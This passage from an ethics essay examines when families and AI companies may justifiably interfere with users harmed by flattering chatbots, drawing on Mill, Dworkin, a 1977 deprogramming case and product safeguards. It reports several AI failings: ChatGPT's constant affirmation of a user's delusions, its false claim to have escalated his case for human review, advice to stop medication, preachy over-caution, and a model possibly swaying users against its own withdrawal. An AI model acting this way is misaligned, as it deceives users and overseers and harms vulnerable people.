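The most common test is to ask what the user would want if fully informed, but this is hard to work out. A user who is sure that ChatGPT has come to life may read an article debunking the idea and conclude that OpenAI planted it. Whoever applies the test then has to imagine what the user would want if he believed the article. According to Feinberg, this goes wrong because we can't believe that other people could rank things so differently from us, so we project our own goals onto them and then call their choices unreasonable.

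Expecting someone to regret a choice may not be enough to justify overriding it. Dworkin imagines a driver who knows all the risks but insists that fastening a seat belt is too much trouble. Dworkin suspects an "evaluative delusion", a mistake about how much something matters, because after a serious crash the driver would admit that the inconvenience had never been so bad. Perhaps he would, but a mountaineer with a broken back might also say that climbing had not been worth the risk, and Dworkin thinks people are entitled to take some very great risks.

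Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, distinguishes between judgements that are mistaken by a standard within the person's own outlook and those that are mistaken only by somebody else's. Ruth's sister appeals to Ruth's own standard if she reminds Ruth that she always put her friends first, but to an outside one if she tells her that talking to a machine is pathetic. The distinction is helpful but hard to apply, because Ben-Moshe includes a person's "true" or "ideal" self in their outlook, and relatives can easily persuade themselves that Ruth's ideal self agrees with them.

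Users who try alternatives can say what they actually prefer, but a fair trial is hard to design. Taking away an assistant for two weeks doesn't give the user two weeks with friends, and anyone who depends on it will feel worst in the first few days. Some users would keep their original preference anyway, like the people who tried flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots side by side and most often chose the flattering one. And if a user declines the trial, forcing it on her is itself an interference that needs justification.

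Later regret is an attractive test because it leaves the final judgment to the user. Dworkin similarly compares parents' restrictions to a bet that the child will one day see they were right. But with false beliefs, the test would miss the people whose beliefs had changed most thoroughly, because the most successful deception leaves the least regret. Most of the Claude users who had taken on delusions or conspiracy theories still held them when researchers read their conversations.

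Regretting a choice later doesn't show that it was involuntary. Arneson imagines young people who start smoking because it suits their image of themselves, knowing that older smokers usually wish they had never begun. They care more about style now and will care more about health later. Under soft paternalism, nobody may stop them, because the choice belongs to the person making it today. Whether this is right is one of the main disagreements between hard and soft paternalists.

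So none of the tests can settle a case alone, but they are still useful as evidence, particularly when a user's own account shows that she fails one. For example, she might say that she slept much better on a holiday without the companion.

### When denial becomes a symptom

Suppose you are the user, and when you say that you are fine, your family replies that people in your condition always say that. To them, you seem rehearsed if you are calm and unstable if you get angry, and if you argue well, the chatbot must have coached you. If you give in and agree that you are ill, they praise your insight. Your family isn't really finding out whether you are ill, because nothing you could say would count in your favour.

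Probability theory supports this complaint. Suppose that Ruth's sister thinks there is a 30% chance that Ruth is deluded. She reckons that 95% of deluded people would deny it and so would 98% of people who aren't. When Ruth denies it, the chance becomes:

(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.98) ≈ 29%

She has learned almost nothing from the denial. With other numbers, a denial could make delusion somewhat more likely, but an admission would then have to make it less likely. Nobody can consistently count both "I'm fine" and "I'm ill" as evidence of illness, because their estimate before Ruth answers has to equal the average of their estimates after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is.

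People who judge whether a user's relationship is harmful have motives of their own. Mill complained that when the public polices private conduct, it seldom thinks of anything except how outrageous it is to live differently. Doctors have shared this failing. The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so a gay man who said he was happy with his partner could seem to be a patient who didn't understand his own condition. Feinberg doubts that the people who wanted to punish gay men cared about those men's good. Many people now find relationships with AI repellent, and a diagnosis would give them a respectable way to express their disgust.

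Enforcing a judgement can do harm even when the judgement is correct. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope lists the developmental value of choice among the standard objections to hard paternalism. People learn to run their lives partly by making their own choices and mistakes. Mill argued that people with any spirit rebel against control and may do the opposite of what they are told. A user whose family confiscates her phone has a new grievance, and her AI companion is sure to agree with her about it.

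### The converts of 1977

These objections have a history outside AI. In the 1970s, some American parents hired "deprogrammers" to make their adult children give up new religions. LeMoult examined in the *Fordham Law Review* whether it was legal to deprogram converts by abducting and restraining them, or through conservatorships, which are court orders that put one adult in the care of another. The theory was that the sects had brainwashed the converts, so their professed happiness didn't reflect their own choice.

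In March 1977, a San Francisco judge placed five members of Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church, all over 21, in the temporary custody of their parents. The appeal judgment in *Katz v. Superior Court* (Sims, 1977) describes more than two weeks of evidence.

The parents had reason to worry. Recruiters used other organisations' names and mentioned the church only after recruits had been with the group for some time. A former member described raising money from seven in the morning until one at night, six days a week. He said he had learned to blame any doubts on his own inability to appreciate what was right. So the church's thinking was as closed to objections as the deprogrammers' was.

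But the evidence about the converts' minds was poor, and some of it treated apparent contentment as a symptom. One father said that his 25-year-old daughter had become childlike and somewhat artificially cheerful, with a higher voice. The parents' psychiatrist, after interviews of about an hour and a quarter, reported wide eyes, set answers and inappropriate smiles in all five converts. A psychologist thought their drawings resembled those of brainwashed prisoners of war. The psychiatrist and the psychologist both admitted that their findings matched no standard diagnosis.

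The converts testified that they were free to leave and wanted to stay. Their experts found no mental illness, and one said that such experiences were usual in religious devotion. The trial judge sided with the parents, explaining, "I could see the love here of a parent for his child." That love was probably real, but it was not evidence that any of the converts had lost the ability to choose.

The Court of Appeal set the orders aside for the two converts who were still contesting them. The law allowed a conservator for anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons". Sims thought those words might mean something when a person was losing property, which a court can measure, but were far too vague to apply to ideas, since advertisers and salesmen use artful persuasion on everyone. Deciding whether faith or "coercive persuasion" had changed the converts would also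 have required a court to judge their religion. California could force treatment on an adult only if that person was "gravely disabled", meaning unable to provide for basic needs such as food, clothing or shelter. The court concluded that allowing forced treatment on lesser grounds would be "to license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control."

The case also shows how the tests of endorsement work in practice. One of the five, Leslie Brown, had already left the church once, thought about it for four days and gone back, so her choice had survived a short trial of the alternative. But within three weeks of the custody order, she and two others changed sides and consented to the conservatorships, which means that by the test of later regret, the parents had been right about three of the five.

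It is unclear, however, what changed the converts' minds. The appeal court had temporarily barred the parents from having anyone try to change the converts' beliefs. The converts' lawyers accused the parents of breaking that order, but the court never decided whether they had. When one convert dismissed her lawyers, they could not establish whether she had done so freely. Her parents' custody could have manufactured her gratitude, just as they said the church had manufactured her happiness. People who had been through deprogramming earlier testified on both sides of the case, and one of them was still in the church.

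Constitutional protection of religion weighed heavily in the ruling, but most AI relationships aren't religious. Sims didn't find that the converts were well, and accepted that reasonable people could disagree about the experts' theory. The "gravely disabled" standard can also miss serious harm, because someone can eat regularly and pay the rent while a delusion wrecks the rest of their life.

California later acted on the deception without overruling the convert. In 1988, its Supreme Court let two former members sue the same church for fraud over recruiters who had denied belonging to it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting* reports. Mill made a similar distinction. He thought people should be free to gamble, but was unsure whether they should be free to keep a gambling-house, because the owner profits from encouraging gamblers. Restricting the company that makes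 a flattering assistant likewise raises fewer objections than restricting its users.

Dick Anthony, who also wrote about the converts, proposed voluntary counselling that took no side on their beliefs. It would have covered the new religions and members' reasons for joining. Such a service can't reach people who stay away, but if someone changes their mind there, custody can't have been the cause.

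### Evidence that doesn't depend on the denial

These objections don't show that interference is always wrong. If a patient's refusal always settled the matter, nobody could treat a man who is starving himself because he believes his food is poisoned. The calculation about Ruth supports the narrower conclusion that if her denial is worth almost nothing as evidence, her sister needs evidence of some other kind.

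A stranger should be able to check that evidence without asking Ruth whether she is ill. An engineer can test whether a machine works, a bank statement shows where the money went, and a landlord knows if the rent has stopped. The oddness of a belief doesn't count, and neither does the cheerfulness of the person who holds it. Suppose that Ruth has slept less than three hours a night for a week, and that this is twenty times as common among deluded people as among others. The chance that she is deluded would rise from 29% to about 89%.

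Her sister should also be able to name in advance what would change her mind. If she can't, she isn't weighing evidence. Somebody else should judge, preferably a person who gains nothing either way.

How sure they need to be depends on what they plan to do. Let B be the good that an interference does if the user really needs it, C the harm it does if she doesn't, and p the chance that she does. On balance the interference does more good than harm if

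p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (B + C)

Dworkin proposes a strict standard for the state. He would rather have ten people ruin themselves than one unjustly lose their liberty. This makes C ten times B, so officials would need to be 91% sure that a person needed the intervention. Even the sleepless Ruth, at 89%, falls just short. If a brief delay would do a tenth as much harm to someone who didn't need it as it would do good to someone who did, being 9% sure would be enough.

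Dworkin's other condition is that the authorities must use a less restrictive method if one would work, even if it costs more. Together these rules favour small, early and reversible steps. Feinberg would accept this weighing only while there was real doubt about whether the choice was voluntary. Once it is clear that the choice was voluntary, he doesn't allow a person's control over their own life to be weighed against other considerations.

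Arneson could add that the history of false diagnoses is a reason for caution, but that leaving people alone also harms some of them. This harm is less visible because nobody holds a hearing when everyone decides not to intervene.

### Three users

Nadia is 38 and talks to an AI companion called Sol for an hour most nights. Her brother thinks this is creepy. She sees friends twice a week and sleeps well. She knows that Sol would agree with her about almost anything, and she finds that restful. Last summer she went three weeks without Sol and was pleased to get back to it.

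Nobody has grounds to interfere with Nadia. She kept her preference after being informed and after a trial, and even a hard paternalist would first have to identify some harm. Her brother may tell her what he thinks, and Mill would encourage him to. If she began cancelling on her friends, that would be a reason to ask how she was.

Martin, 57, believes he has designed an engine that runs on tap water. His AI assistant has checked the figures and called them sound. He has spent £30,000 on the engine and plans to transfer his last £50,000 to a workshop on Friday.

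Martin is close to Mill's man on the bridge. He wants to own a successful engine company and doesn't want to pay for a machine that can't work, so he is acting because of his ignorance, and the loss would be hard to reverse. There is still time to warn him, so his wife should start by doing that and offering to pay for an independent engineer to test the engine. If he won't wait, a soft paternalist could support delaying the payment by two weeks, provided someone has the authority to do it, since Martin would lose only that time if the engine is real.

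His wife may not need a paternalist argument. If half of the savings are hers, she can refuse, for her own sake, to release her half. Mill says that a man who can no longer support his family because of his extravagance deserves blame for failing them, not for the extravagance itself.

If the engine fails the test and Martin replies that the engineer didn't understand the design, as his assistant has told him at length, it is hard to say whether he has made an informed choice. Stubbornness towards experts is common among inventors, including some good ones, and doesn't amount to incapacity. The California rules that took effect a few months after the custody orders are a sensible guide. They allowed a conservator for the property of someone substantially unable to manage money or to resist fraud or undue influence, but isolated incidents of improvidence weren't enough to prove that inability.

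If Martin pays his bills and looks after his other affairs, the soft paternalist has to let him pay the £50,000. Arneson's argument would support blocking the payment anyway, since that would save Martin from poverty and leave him free to do almost everything else. If he has stopped sleeping and thinks the engineer works for an oil company, he needs a psychiatric assessment, and there is a case for protecting his account in the meantime. That would still not require anyone to make him stop believing in the engine.

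Tess, who is 24, wants to stop using her companion app. She has deleted it five times and reinstalled it each time, usually after midnight. One afternoon she installs a blocker, gives her brother the password and makes him promise not to tell her what it is at night. At one in the morning she calls him to say she has changed her mind.

Tess's brother should refuse, because a change of mind at one in the morning is what she wanted to guard against. Dworkin's model for this is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens and told them to ignore any later order to release him. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, make a similar distinction for AI systems that try to improve people's lives. They accept "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher-order goals, but object to anyone else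 setting those goals.

The promise covers only what Tess asked for. Her brother can't use it to block her messages to a boyfriend he dislikes. She also needs to be able to cancel it. On Arneson's reading of Feinberg, a voluntary decision can bind a person's future self, so Tess could in principle lock herself out permanently. Mill thought people should have some freedom to withdraw from almost every agreement except those about money. For a promise between a brother and sister, Mill's view is safer. Tess could cancel at any time during the day, starting the next day, so a mistake would affect her for only one night.

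If she hadn't made the request that afternoon, her brother would have less justification for acting against what she prefers, because many people say they should use an app less but don't want anyone to make them. He would have to ask her first, at a time of day when she could easily say no.

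## What can AI companies do about a harm the user does not report?

The company behind Ruth's assistant can search its records for signs of trouble without waiting for her to complain. It has every message she sent about the formula, the time she sent it, and every reply that called the theory a breakthrough. Her doctor, by contrast, has to ask how she spends her evenings. But the company can't tell that the choir now rehearses without her unless she mentions it.

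### What OpenAI could have seen

The most detailed public evidence of what such records contain comes from the ChatGPT conversations of Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter who thought he had made a mathematical discovery. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler analyses these conversations, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield.

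Adler ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and made public. These automated tools check each message for a particular quality. They flagged "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks and affirmation of his "uniqueness" in more than 90%, according to Landymore in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

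Adler ran the classifiers months after the conversations ended, so the results show what OpenAI could have detected at the time, but not that its systems flagged anything. OpenAI had not said whether it was using the classifiers on live conversations. In *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, Nolan (2025) reports Adler's view that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

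The percentages would be easier to interpret alongside a figure for ordinary conversations. An assistant should keep agreeing with someone whose spreadsheet is correct, so a classifier that looks for agreement will flag many harmless chats. But unlike a rating or a complaint, the classifier's result doesn't depend on how the user felt.

When Brooks eventually realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally", and a few hours later it said that the conversation had been marked for human review as a high-severity incident. None of this was true. ChatGPT could not request a human review or see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation. Its claims were so convincing that Adler, who had spent four years at OpenAI, asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. OpenAI confirmed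 that it had not.

False assurances like these can reduce complaints further, since a user who believes that the chatbot has filed a report has little reason to file another. Brooks was sceptical and wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, describing severe psychological harm and offering the transcripts. Support replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. He wrote again, and support sent a general message saying that chatbots make mistakes and advising him to give bad answers a thumbs-down. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, with no more success.

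OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. The company said it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, for example by directing them to professional help and encouraging breaks in long sessions.

### Acting on millions of flags

Finding possible cases is easier than deciding what to do about them. OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania implies about 560,000 people a week if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, the figure given in Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. Suppose that a classifier catches all of them and wrongly flags just 1% of everyone else:

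560,000 + 1% × 799,440,000 ≈ 8.55 million people flagged each week

If a trained reviewer spent five minutes on each person flagged, OpenAI would need nearly 18,000 full-time reviewers, so it would have to leave most cases to software. About 93% of the people flagged would be fine, so an automatic response to all of them would do more good than harm only if the harm to a user who was fine was less than a fourteenth of the benefit to one who wasn't. Suggesting a break might well meet that standard, but closing the account would not.

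A company must also decide what to search for. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) explores having a second language model check each message and reply, along with the earlier conversation, for signs of one-sided attachment to the chatbot. Such a system would probably flag Nadia, who talks to her companion Sol most nights and is doing well. It might not flag Ruth, because she treats her assistant more like a colleague.

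### A less flattering default

A company can change how its assistant treats all users, so that it does not have to identify the ones being harmed. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's assistant Claude, has said that the company wants Claude to treat users' theories critically and to express concern if it detects mood shifts or grandiose thoughts (Longreads, *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens*, 2025).

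Making the assistant franker is the measure most likely to reach a user who feels fine, because she doesn't have to ask for it or suspect that anything is wrong. Ruth might have ignored a franker assistant, but she would have had a reason to doubt the theory before she gave up choir for it.

The assistant also has to stay frank over time. If it doubts Ruth's formula in March but praises it by June, it has only delayed the problem. Askell said that chatbots can have difficulty recognising when a long conversation has become absurd.

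When the judgement is wrong, the inconvenience to each person is usually small. A user with a good idea has to answer some needless objections, and someone writing a story about a prophet may get an unwelcome question about how they are sleeping. But this affects an enormous number of people. In January 2026, OpenAI promised to deal with "overly cautious or preachy responses", which suggests that users had noticed them.

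### Is it paternalistic to change a default?

An assistant has default behaviour before the user chooses anything. Ruth never asked for one that would call her theory a breakthrough whether or not it was. Training produced that behaviour, and if the company trains the next version differently, Ruth can still work on her formula every night. A company that stops its product from praising bad astronomy isn't interfering with the user's choices, any more than a friend who declines to praise a bad poem is interfering with the poet's.

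The argument is weaker when a company takes away something people have come to rely on. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. It had already withdrawn an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in April. Users began protesting the removal within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

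*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts with the hashtag from nine days that August. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for practical purposes such as creative work. Some users objected mainly to having no say. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", and another compared the decision to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away".

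Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a campaign for users' rights, but the statistical evidence is weak. Rights-based language appeared in 51.6% of posts with words like "forced", but there were only 31 such posts, and describing a change as "forced" is already close to making a claim about rights. Posts that described the lost choice in plainer terms used rights-based language no more often than the rest. The 1,482 posts also came from just 381 accounts, and people who were content with the change had little reason to use the hashtag.

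A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted roughly 57,000 posts by main theme. Users' rights and AI governance accounted for 9.7% of the posts, while experiences with GPT-4o and views of OpenAI's behavior together accounted for 30.2%.

Some observers saw the protests as a warning sign. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's concern that a model attuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its withdrawal. It also suggests interpreting the protests as grief over a lost attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss".

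Users' affection for GPT-4o was poor evidence that the model was good for them. But a company that dismisses their objections as a symptom repeats the mistake experts made about the converts of 1977. Many protesters also gave reasons unrelated to friendship. For example, a person who has built a business around one model's writing style can lose something real when that model disappears.

OpenAI (2026) replied to the protests in January, when it announced it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that it had brought the model back because some paying users wanted more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It added that newer models had settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure understates the demand, since most people use ChatGPT without paying and could not choose GPT-4o.

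OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o to concentrate on the models most people used. It did not say the decision was for its users' own good. Companies often discontinue products for such reasons, and people rarely call it paternalism. If OpenAI had withdrawn the model to protect people who wanted to keep it, the motive would have been paternalistic, even though the users would have lost the same thing.

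So a company can make its assistant more truthful without being paternalistic, but it should take more care when ending a relationship it has encouraged. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Keeping access to the old model is the kindest option for a grieving user, but it would also leave Ruth with the assistant that misled her.

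### A duty of loyalty

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that companies owe users more than a choice of products. Doctors, lawyers and investment advisers are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act in a client's interests and not to profit at the client's expense without consent. Their clients usually can't judge the advice for themselves. Erickson thinks a company takes on similar duties when it designs a chatbot to seem like an understanding adviser.

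Such a duty would cover unperceived harm, because a fiduciary's obligations don't depend on the client noticing a breach. The company could not prolong Ruth's evenings to increase its revenue, however much she enjoyed them. Its assistant would have to admit uncertainty, sometimes challenge her, and disclose conflicts of interest, such as funding from a lender whose loans it recommends.

Erickson answers the objection that a chatbot is a tool like a hammer by saying that hammers don't give personal advice, and that the duty could fall on the companies anyway. This seems right. Erickson also argues that such duties are feasible because medical offices and law firms manage to meet theirs. This is less convincing, because a doctor can examine a patient and ask questions, while a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users and knows many of them only through what they type.

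Erickson does not want this duty to authorise the company to overrule people, and would let a chatbot answer questions about vaping, with a warning about the risks. Whether the chatbot should do more than warn might depend on how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is sudden or gradual, and whether it affects anyone else. The harm from Ruth's lost evenings is gradual and mostly affects her, so the duty would oblige the company to be honest with her but probably not to stop her.

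### Modes that users choose

A company could also let users decide how much they want to be challenged. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every provider offer at least one optional mode that it trains and tests for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks the problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them when it matters.

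The proposal would change the training as well as the tone. Take someone who keeps asking whether a silent love interest is just busy. A comforting answer may be reasonable once, but weeks of comforting answers can delay an honest look at the situation, and ratings of single replies will never register the delay. Anderson and colleagues suggest several ways to capture it:

- Score each reply for qualities that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user consider another person's perspective. This is cheap, but researchers would have to confirm that the qualities lead to better outcomes.
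- Train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and use its predictions as a reward.
- Ask consenting users days or weeks later about regret, clarity or progress, and favour the kinds of conversation that turned out better. This costs the most.

Measuring users' regret would miss most lasting delusions, but Anderson and colleagues also count more accurate beliefs among the outcomes that matter. Measuring the accuracy of users' beliefs would help if it didn't rely on the users' own opinions.

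In this mode, the assistant would watch conversations for patterns such as growing certainty based on weak evidence, repeated requests for reassurance, or disrupted sleep. It might first point out the pattern, then challenge the user, and suggest outside help only if the stakes were high. It would explain its objections in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or leave the mode at any time.

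This is Anderson and colleagues' answer to the charge of paternalism, and it is a good but partial one. A user who asks for a coach has little reason to object to being coached, and a mistake does little harm because the user can switch back. They accept that some paternalism remains, because defaults, labels and the design of the menu still steer people, and they want outsiders to audit those choices too.

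Users who feel fine may never choose an optional mode. A user has a reason to switch on the coach if she suspects that the assistant flatters her, but not if she thinks the praise is deserved. People may choose a coach for other reasons, though. If Ruth switched it on because she wanted to get her theory published, a competent coach would soon ask her to calculate the orbit of Neptune.

### Prompts to pause

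Companies can discourage long sessions without knowing whether a user is being harmed. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may suggest a break after extended use. Adler suggests that it also nudge people to end long sessions and start new ones, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can become less reliable as a conversation grows. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* lists another of Adler's suggestions, making the chatbot slower to ask follow-up questions, which give a tired user a reason to stay.

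Such prompts would reach Ruth at half past one in the morning even if she was content. But she could dismiss them with one tap, and after two weeks she might stop reading them. Starting a new conversation partway through might have helped Brooks, but it would help Ruth less because her assistant's memory carries the formula into every chat.

A prompt that asks for something specific might help more. The assistant could ask Ruth to write down tonight what result would show that the formula is wrong, and ask her again in the morning. If she is fine, she loses only a minute. The risk could be greater for someone who is upset and has nobody else to talk to at that hour, because a suggestion to step away could feel like a rejection.

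### A contact named in advance

Since May 2026, adults have been able to name someone whom OpenAI may alert if they seem to be in danger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The user chooses one adult in ChatGPT's settings, such as a friend or relative.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. Nothing is active until then.
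3. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch first and offers some opening lines.
4. A small team of trained people reviews the situation, with the aim of finishing within an hour.
5. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app. It says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and asks them to check in. It includes no part of the conversation.

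The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

The feature could help people who tell a chatbot what they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her parents, best friend or therapist. She died by suicide before the feature existed, so nobody can know whether she would have used it. A psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic told NPR that people who have never opened up about such thoughts may be reluctant to sign up, partly because they believe they are a burden to others.

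Many users may not know that they can sign up for Trusted Contact. A producer for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) opened a new account in September, and ChatGPT never mentioned the feature. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of another app. The feature did not yet work in voice conversations. OpenAI spoke of "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

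A wrong alert can frighten a friend and reveal something private, but the user has agreed to that risk and chosen who receives the alert. It would be far more dangerous for the company to call the police. In September 2025, OpenAI said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Nolan describes the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with schizoaffective disorder who came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside ChatGPT. After an altercation, his father called the police, hoping they would take Taylor for a psychiatric assessment. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead.

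Trusted Contact does not help a euphoric user. Ruth has never mentioned self-harm, and most people who believe they are about to change astronomy wouldn't either. Brooks described suicidal thoughts in connection with learning the truth. If someone like him had named a contact, the alert might come only after the delusion had collapsed, and only if he told ChatGPT how he felt.

OpenAI based the feature on its alerts for parents, which have the same gap. These notify a parent or guardian when a teenager's linked account shows signs of acute distress. A fifteen-year-old who is happily giving up her friends for a chatbot isn't in acute distress. Watching over a child is easier to justify than watching over an adult, but a wrong alert may do more damage, for instance if the teenager was writing about the parents.

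Psychiatric advance directives are more flexible. In one, a person who is well writes down how they want others to treat them in a future crisis, and can often name someone to make decisions for them.

| | Trusted Contact | Parental alerts | Psychiatric advance directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | An adult who signs up | A teenager with a linked account | An adult who writes one while well |
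| What sets it off | Talk of self-harm that reviewers find seriously concerning | Signs of acute distress | Usually, losing the ability to make treatment decisions |
| What happens | The contact gets a short message | The parent gets an alert | Clinicians consult the person's instructions or chosen decision-maker |
| Does it cover euphoria? | Only if self-harm comes up | Probably not | Yes, if the person loses that ability |

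The main advantage of a directive is that people can describe their own warning signs. Someone with bipolar disorder may know that their episodes begin with sleeping three hours a night and planning to buy a hotel. A chatbot company could offer something similar. Between her two episodes, Ms. A might have asked the company to alert a friend if she began looking for her dead brother in the chats again.

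An alert on these terms would be hard to call paternalistic, because it would apply the user's own judgement about herself. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* already advises people to discuss with their contact what support could look like, so the company would mainly have to let them choose what sets off the alert. It would also have to decide what happens when a euphoric user cancels. Some legal systems let people use a directive to request treatment that they expect to refuse later. A milder version would be a day's delay before a cancellation takes effect, like the one for Tess's app blocker.

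However, people mostly write directives after they have been ill. Brooks had no history of mental illness, and Ruth has never had a reason to list her warning signs.

### A channel for worried relatives

Ruth's sister has noticed the change and would like to tell the company, but OpenAI's reporting pages give her no obvious way to do so. The *Report Content* form is for potential policy violations and illegal content, and OpenAI asks for links on it. The company's help page explains how to report conversations, shared links, custom chatbots and forum posts. The sister has no link to Ruth's private chats, and having a bad theory about the planets doesn't break OpenAI's rules.

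Some people have turned to the authorities instead. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* mentions a mother who complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication and to stop listening to his parents. A regulator may eventually act on a pattern of such complaints, but it is unlikely to help an individual family quickly.

A company could take reports from relatives under the rule that applies to doctors in the United States, who may listen to a patient's family without telling them anything. It would accept the sister's account without confirming that Ruth was a user. It could then run its classifiers on Ruth's recent conversations and, if they found months of unbroken agreement, make the assistant more careful with her. This would reach a user who feels fine, using both her sister's observations and evidence that only the company has.

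Inviting worried relatives to write in would also let anyone with a grudge prompt a company to examine someone's private conversations. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, a woman alleges that her former boyfriend, while stalking her, used ChatGPT to produce false clinical reports that portrayed her as abusive and dangerous. He sent them to her family, friends and colleagues, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A man like this could send the same reports to a company that accepted messages from relatives. So a message should never be enough by itself to restrict an account or reveal anything about its owner, and the company should tell users that such messages can lead to a check.

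The woman in this case had also asked OpenAI for help. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that, according to her complaint, the company called her notice "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. A reporting channel is of little use unless someone with the authority to act reads the reports, as Brooks also found.

### Restricting access

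The most intrusive step a company can take by itself is to close an account. According to the same lawsuit, OpenAI's automated system deactivated the man's account in August 2025 after flagging it for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". The next day, a member of the safety team reviewed and restored the account, which included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". Police arrested the man the following January, and he faced four felony charges. A judge has since said the account will stay blocked.

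Companies often promise human review as protection against false alarms, but a reviewer can also dismiss a real alarm from the software, as happened here if the allegations are true.

That block protects other people, so even Mill could accept it. Blocking Ruth for her own good would be much harder to defend. She would lose her notes, her evening routine and something she thinks of as an ally all at once, and the GPT-4o protests suggest she might take it badly. If the company had misjudged her, it would have taken these from a woman with a harmless hobby. She could also open a competitor's app within minutes and start again with an assistant that knew nothing about the concerns.

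A company could impose narrower limits, such as switching off the assistant's memory of the formula or stopping it from discussing the theory after midnight. The young man who trusted Noah accepted similar limits as part of his safety plan, with people around him whom he had come to trust. Imposing the same limits on Ruth without her agreement would still be paternalistic, and she would probably take them as proof that somebody wanted to suppress her discovery.
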